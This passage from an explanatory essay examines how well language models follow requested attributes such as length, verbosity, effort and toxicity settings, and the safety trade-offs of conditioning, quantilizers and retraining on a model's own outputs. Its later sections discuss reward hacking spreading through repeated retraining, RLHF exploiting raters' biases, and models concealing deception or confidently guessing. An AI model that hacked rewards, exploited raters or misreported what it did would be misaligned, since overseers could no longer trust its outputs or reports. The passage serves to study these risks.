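For shorter texts, the same generation of models did much better. *BeLLMan* (2025) asked for summaries of 100 research papers at lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. GPT-4o's median lengths were close to those requested, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Adding the word "exactly" to the prompt noticeably improved Gemma 3 27B's results. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) found that most models wrote too much when given a plain request, and that asking them to plan and count their words helped. The models may have been drifting towards their usual length, which would explain why they overshot short requests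 and undershot very long ones.

More recent models also vary a great deal. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave twenty models a set of military documents and asked for a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Average length in words | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
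| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Seven of the twenty models never exceeded the limit, and eleven exceeded it in more than half of their briefs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words per brief without a limit, so the request shortened its briefs by two-thirds.

General ability doesn't explain which models kept to the 3,000-word limit. Claude Opus 5 wrote better briefs than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 but nearly always exceeded the limit. It may have prioritized completeness over length, which would have been a mistake because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut off everything after 3,000 words before grading. Staying under a limit is also easier than hitting a target. GPT-6 Astra's briefs all met the limit, but even the longest, at 2,504 words, would have been about 17% too short if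 the user had wanted exactly 3,000.

### Training a model to reason for a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow length requests. It was a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and longer working costs more. They added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to 40,000 maths problems, with n drawn evenly from 100 to 4,000, and used this reward:

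reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short therefore earns 0.7.

Aggarwal and Welleck then requested 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, on maths and on other subjects:

| Subject | Error in the average length | Typical error of one response | Typical error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
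| Maths | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 33% |

The 3% error they emphasise is an average, so responses that are too long offset those that are too short. It would be zero if half the responses were 20% too long and half were 20% too short. The typical error, again the root mean square, is more useful to someone who needs each response to fit a length limit.

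The weaker results outside maths are some of the best evidence in this area on out-of-distribution requests, because Aggarwal and Welleck knew what their training data contained. The requested lengths were all within the training range, but the reinforcement learning had paired them only with maths problems. The new subjects don't fully explain the weaker results, because errors on the general-knowledge questions were largest for long requests, probably because there was little left to work out after the first few hundred tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck measured length errors only inside the training range, so their results don't cover requests beyond 4,000 tokens.

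Controlling the length of a response can reduce its accuracy. In one example, L1 had 512 tokens to solve a problem whose answer is 540, but it added two numbers incorrectly and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it answered correctly. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common in long responses as in short ones. An earlier method, S1, forces the length from outside by stopping the model when it reaches the budget or inserting the word "Wait" if it finishes too soon. L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1 at 512 and 1,024 tokens.

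Two later projects differ in who chooses the length. *CtrlCoT* (2026) returns to attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, labeling worked solutions of various lengths with their token counts so that users can request a count later. *LACONIC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to keep the average length near a budget of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The developer sets this budget during training, and users can't change it.

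### Verbosity and effort settings

OpenAI's help pages list a verbosity setting for GPT-5 models that can be low, medium or high. The company says this setting influences the level of detail but doesn't set a hard limit. Developers can also set a maximum number of tokens but not a minimum, and OpenAI advises them to request a minimum in the prompt.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user complained that GPT-5.1 ignored the low verbosity setting when reasoning was off. Another disagreed and posted what appeared to be hidden instructions to the model, in which low, medium and high became 1, 2 and 5 on a ten-point scale. If this is accurate, the setting reaches the model as a number in its input text, much as SteerLM's labels do. The posts are unconfirmed and include no measurements.

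Anthropic offers an effort setting for its Claude models. In its documentation, it advises developers to lower the setting to save time and money, but warns of "some reduction in capability". Most Claude models default to high effort, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. In its training material, Anthropic calls effort a "behavioral signal", which is a much weaker guarantee than a token budget.

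The effort setting also changes several behaviors at once. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort, the model reads more files, checks more of its work and does more of a task before consulting the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask for missing information. Someone who lowers effort to save money may not want more questions, but Anthropic designed the setting to work this way and discloses it.

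Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues provide an independent test. They ran five models at low and high effort on their planning task, with the 3,000-word limit in place:

| Model | Words at low effort | Words at high effort | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,344 | 2,399 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,260 | 2,375 | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,065 | 2,246 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,922 | 5,453 | 11% |
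| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,584 | 2,321 | 47% |

Raising the setting increased the amount of reasoning by a factor of ten to a hundred, but the briefs' quality scores changed by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, and didn't consistently rise. Briefs are only one kind of task, and more reasoning may matter more for a hard maths problem or a large program.

Every model also wrote a longer brief at high effort, although the request and word limit stayed the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, this matches Anthropic's documentation, which says that effort affects all the tokens a model produces, not just its reasoning. Switching from high effort to low shortens Sonnet 5's brief by about a third but barely changes the length of GPT-6 Astra's.

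## What the failures mean for letting users set a model's behaviour

A model that sometimes fails to produce the attribute values users request may still be better than one that doesn't accept such requests, because without settings the developer chooses one mix of attributes for everybody. In SteerLM's ethics statement, Dong and colleagues prefer to give developers explicit control over a model's values rather than dictate values that developers can't adjust. A game studio may want a character that turns hostile in some scenes, and red teams, who deliberately provoke models to find their weaknesses, may want toxic text for testing.

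Writers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, make a different argument, that conditioning is safer than unrestricted optimisation. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares two ways to get a picture of a cat. One is to adjust an image until a classifier gives it the highest possible cat score, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The other is to train a model on captioned pictures and ask for one captioned "cat", which produces a normal picture of a cat.

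The same should hold for behaviour. If nobody in the training data knocks over a vase, a model that imitates the high-scoring episodes probably won't knock one over either, even if the score ignores vases. *Take 13*, another forum post, applies this to chatbots. RLHF pushes a model towards the highest possible score, even if that means exploiting raters' biases. A model asked for a score that is high but that people still get regularly should exploit raters less, though according to the post it also tends to perform worse.

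The sudoku experiment described earlier supports this, since the generator that imitated good examples produced far more valid grids than the one trained to maximise its score. But the argument assumes that ordinary behaviour is safe. SteerLM's training data include toxic and violent replies, so staying close to the data protects users only if the labels separate the bad replies from the good ones.

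### The comparison with a quantilizer

The forum writers often compare a conditioned model to a *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks ordinary actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

Picking from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as before, so it can make harm at most ten times as likely too. For example, suppose one ordinary reply in 10,000 is harmful in a way that the scorer misses:

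| The model picks from | Largest possible share of harmful replies |
|---|---|
| All replies | 0.01% |
| The top 10% | 0.1% |
| The top 1% | 1% |
| The top 0.01% | 100% |

A perfectly trained conditioned model has the same protection, with the coverage α in place of q. This limit stopped Russo's method from making rare but excellent actions common. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how rare the requested value is, not how high. A request for a middling humour value that occurs once in 1,000 replies has a weaker guarantee than a request for the top tenth.

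*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than plain imitation, which seems right. The commenter was more worried about training data that were unsafe from the start.

The guarantee also offers little protection if ordinary behaviour carries a small risk of enormous harm, because ten times that risk may be unacceptable. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the limits multiply, so if a chatbot picks each of ten replies from the top tenth, a harmful plan spread over all ten could become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

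### When a request is too extreme

If no reply in the data has the requested value, α is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, which introduces software for training conditioned models, lists such requests as a possible benefit. Users could request a reward of 2 when no training example scored above 1.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) like that a Decision Transformer lets people choose an exact level of reward, which they compare to quantilizing. But this control also makes it easy to ask for far more reward than the model can achieve, so they consider a Decision Transformer more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used by "an uncareful user".

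Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked for research far beyond what people could write might imitate its best guess at a superhuman AI's output, and that this AI might be hostile. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it had almost certainly come from a computer. The concern only follows if the model works by inferring where a text came from, which they treat as a plausible hypothesis. It applies less to a request for humour 9, which plenty of people can meet.

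Scoring errors are a more immediate problem. The earlier calculation assumed normally distributed errors, so a higher request still brings higher quality, though less than the user asked for. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this result depends on how common extreme errors are. They treat an output's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and study the outputs that score above a threshold. If extreme errors are rare enough, as with normal errors, average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided quality has no upper limit. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones aren't very rare, but quality is not, average quality eventually falls back to that of ordinary outputs.

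For example, suppose the quality of replies is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer measures it exactly, except that a glitch adds ten points to one random reply in 10,000.

| Requested score | Share of these replies with the glitch | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| Above 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| Above 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| Above 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

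Raising the request from 2 to 3 helps, but at 5 the user gets average replies that the scorer rates as superb.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were close to normally distributed. This suggests that extreme errors are rare, although the scores reflect quality as well as error. Kwa and colleagues also expect real errors to depend on quality, while their theorems about thresholds assume that they don't. A bounded scale helps too, because users can't ask SteerLM for a humour score of 50. But a glitch can still be scored 9, and on a prompt where real 9s are rarer than such glitches, a request for 9 mostly produces glitches.

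### Retraining on the model's own best outputs

A model that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks discusses getting past this limit by letting the model act, adding its episodes to the training data and training it again. Marks favours always asking for a top percentile of past scores, so that the target rises as the model improves.

The danger is that the model may find a *reward hack*, a way to score highly without doing what its developers wanted. Marks acknowledges that after enough rounds, hacking or deception could become normal in the data. Commenters on the post discuss how quickly this would happen.

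Marks considers a model that has 10,000 stored episodes, is asked for the top 5%, and has just found a hack by chance. Of the 500 episodes in the top 5%, 499 contain no hack. A model that hacked every time would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make hacking only slightly more common, which gives people time to step in.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that a capable model learns how its environment works, so one example could be enough to teach it the hack. The commenter added that if most scores are near 100 and one is 10,000, the model should conclude it was wrong about the range of possible scores and aim much higher. Marks replied that a program sets the target by counting stored episodes, so the model's beliefs about the range don't affect the target. The model also learns to behave as it did in past episodes with the requested score, which is different from trying to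 get that score.

Marks is right that a perfectly trained model asked for the top 5% would hack once in 500 episodes. The commenter's worry applies better to other requests. If someone asks for exactly 10,000 points, the only matching episode is the hack, so even a perfectly trained model would repeat it immediately. A real network that generalises from one example might also hack more often than a perfectly trained one.

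Even in Marks's case, the hack spreads quickly if nobody intervenes. The table assumes perfect training, a hack that outscores everything else, and a fresh set of the model's own episodes after each round. The last column tests a safeguard that Marks suggests, keeping half the data human:

| Training round | Hacking rate, only the model's own episodes | Hacking rate, half the data human |
|---|---|---|
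| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The human episodes slow the spread but don't stop it, because the hacks outscore them and eventually fill the whole top 5%. If the model were trained without human data, someone who checked 100 of its episodes after each round would have an 18% chance of seeing a hack after the first round and a 98% chance after the second. That may be soon enough, if the checker can recognise the hack.

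SteerLM retrains on its own replies only once, which limits the risk of hacking. Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to hacking, since human raters confirmed that Quark had made its model less toxic. But Quark penalises its model for drifting from the original during training, and Marks's basic scheme has no such penalty.

### Failures that nobody notices

If a user asks for humour and gets a flat reply, the user can see the problem and try a higher setting, which takes a few seconds. Toxicity is different because a developer may set it to 0 once and never read the replies. The people who do read them may not know that the setting exists.

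Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Suppose a chatbot set to toxicity 0 writes a toxic reply to one prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of finding no toxic replies, but a service that answers a million prompts a day would send 100 of them daily. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 replies with no failures. SteerLM's toxicity test used 100 prompts per setting. Even if all 100 replies had been harmless, the true failure rate could have been 3%.

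Tests need far fewer replies when they target the topics that cause failures, but the developer has to think of those topics first. If all the failures come from one topic that makes up a thousandth of the traffic, and a tenth of the replies on that topic are toxic, 50 prompts about it would almost certainly reveal the problem.

Some failures look like successes. The billing chatbot from the earlier example guesses even when correctness is set to its highest level. A customer who has chosen that setting has more reason to believe the answer, so the setting makes the error worse.

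### Who should control which attributes

Dong and colleagues note that malicious users could ask for toxic or violent replies. They suggest giving users only some of the settings, unless they demonstrate an acceptable use for the others. A reasonable way to divide the settings is by who suffers if someone misuses them or they fail. Too much humour or length mostly affects the user who asked for it, while toxic text often reaches other people. There is little reason to let anyone lower correctness outside fiction or testing.

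This restriction only works if the developer runs the model. NVIDIA published a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM for anyone to download, and whoever runs it can write any label string. Even on a company's servers, SteerLM's labels are ordinary text, so the company has to stop users from typing their own into a message. A separate channel for settings, as in MANCELLE, would make this easier. Hubinger and colleagues add that trying a new request takes far fewer resources than training a model, so one careful developer offers little protection once others have equally capable models.

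An attribute can also change when users have no setting for it. If funny replies in the training data are often crude, a user who can only change humour may still make the replies cruder. The developer can add a fixed request for toxicity 0, but very funny replies with no toxicity may be rare in the data, so the model may not follow that request.

Dong and colleagues left hate speech and personal information out of SteerLM's labels because they always want both to be absent, but they trained on all the Open Assistant conversations without filtering them. A model with no label for hate speech reproduces it as often as it appears in training replies that have the other requested values. Requesting toxicity 0 probably removes most hate speech, but it may not remove personal information, which can appear in a polite reply.

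Developers could instead train with these labels, set them permanently to 0 and hide them from users. But the model would then also learn to produce hate speech on request, which is risky if anyone can download the model. Filtering the worst examples out of the data avoids this, though the filter will miss some.

### Limiting settings to covered values

A developer could let users choose only values that are common enough in the training data for their prompt. If the minimum were 1%, a perfectly trained model could make a harmful reply at most 100 times as likely as it is in that data. A similar rule helped Ding and colleagues' agents where good episodes were rare.

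Hubinger and colleagues suggest a related rule for deciding how much to ask for. The developer lists increasingly unlikely requests, measures the results, and stops when the results no longer improve. In the glitch example, this would mean stopping at 3. The developer would have to measure quality with something other than the original scorer, because its scores keep rising.

The main drawback of limiting users to labels seen in training is that it blocks requests that would have worked. Allowing only the label strings in SteerLM's training data would block at least 96% of possible label strings. Yet MANCELLE often handled new mixtures of familiar features. Coverage is also hard to measure for a single prompt, because most prompts occur only once in the data. A developer would have to estimate it with another model, which may be least accurate on unusual prompts.

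A coverage test doesn't help with hidden causes either. Maximum correctness was common in the billing chatbot's training data, so a request for it would pass the test, but the chatbot would still be guessing.

### Publishing curves of requested and achieved values

A graph of requested against achieved values would show users what a setting does. From MANCELLE's curve, for instance, a user could see that the lower half of the strength scale has little effect.

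A developer can afford to measure one curve for each attribute. For SteerLM, testing seven attributes at ten values each on 20 kinds of prompt, with 100 replies per combination, would require 140,000 replies. Testing every pair of attributes together would require 4.2 million. Automated scoring makes even the larger test possible, but human ratings at that scale would be very expensive, and a developer who retrains the model has to repeat the tests.

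An average can also hide the failures that matter most, as SteerLM's toxicity averages might. A useful curve would show the spread, the worst replies and any changes in the other attributes, using values from a scorer not used in training. Even then, 100 replies per test are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000.

### Scoring and resampling outputs

A program can generate several replies and keep the one closest to the request, which let a small Llama model beat GPT-4.1 at rewriting texts. *Explained Simply*, a forum post on quantilizers, notes that keeping the best of N samples works almost as well as a quantilizer. This method also has a similar guarantee, since it makes any reply at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

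The number of attempts a user needs depends on how often the model misses. If 30% of replies meet the request, four attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one that does. If only 1% do, a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts. Resampling is practical for values the model produces reasonably often, but it takes far more attempts for the rare values that users may struggle with most.

Resampling replies takes much less computation when it is used to filter out toxicity, because the program only tries again when the scorer flags a reply. If the scorer flags 1% of replies, the program generates and scores about 1.01 replies per prompt on average. The user has to wait for the whole reply before seeing any of it, though.

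The scorer's mistakes carry over into the output. If it misses a fifth of toxic replies, those replies still reach users. A scorer that wrongly flags a dialect will remove that dialect from the output, and one without access to the billing accounts will pass every guess about them.

### Telling the user when a request was not met

SteerLM refused to tell a joke when humour was set to 6. A program could have compared that setting with the scorer's rating of the reply, then added a note that the reply scored lower than requested and that 9 might work better. This needs only one scoring step, and it gives the user a reason to change the setting instead of giving up.

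Warnings work badly for rare failures. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is toxic, and the scorer catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. About 100 of every 101 warnings would be false, and users would learn to ignore them. False alarms matter less when the program resamples, because the user just gets another harmless reply. A warning beside a toxic reply also comes too late, so the program should withhold the reply if resampling fails.

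A scorer can't report behaviour it has no access to, such as whether a chatbot looked up an account before answering, but the model itself might be able to. *Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses three papers on training models to report their own deceptive behaviour. One hope is that this training corrects the dishonesty itself. Another is that it creates a separate output channel that the model uses only for honest statements.

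Failing to produce a requested value usually isn't deception, so even a model that reliably reports its lies may not report this failure. The billing chatbot could imitate the staff's confidence without lying and without detecting that it was guessing. A log of whether the software opened the account would be more reliable than the chatbot's own report.
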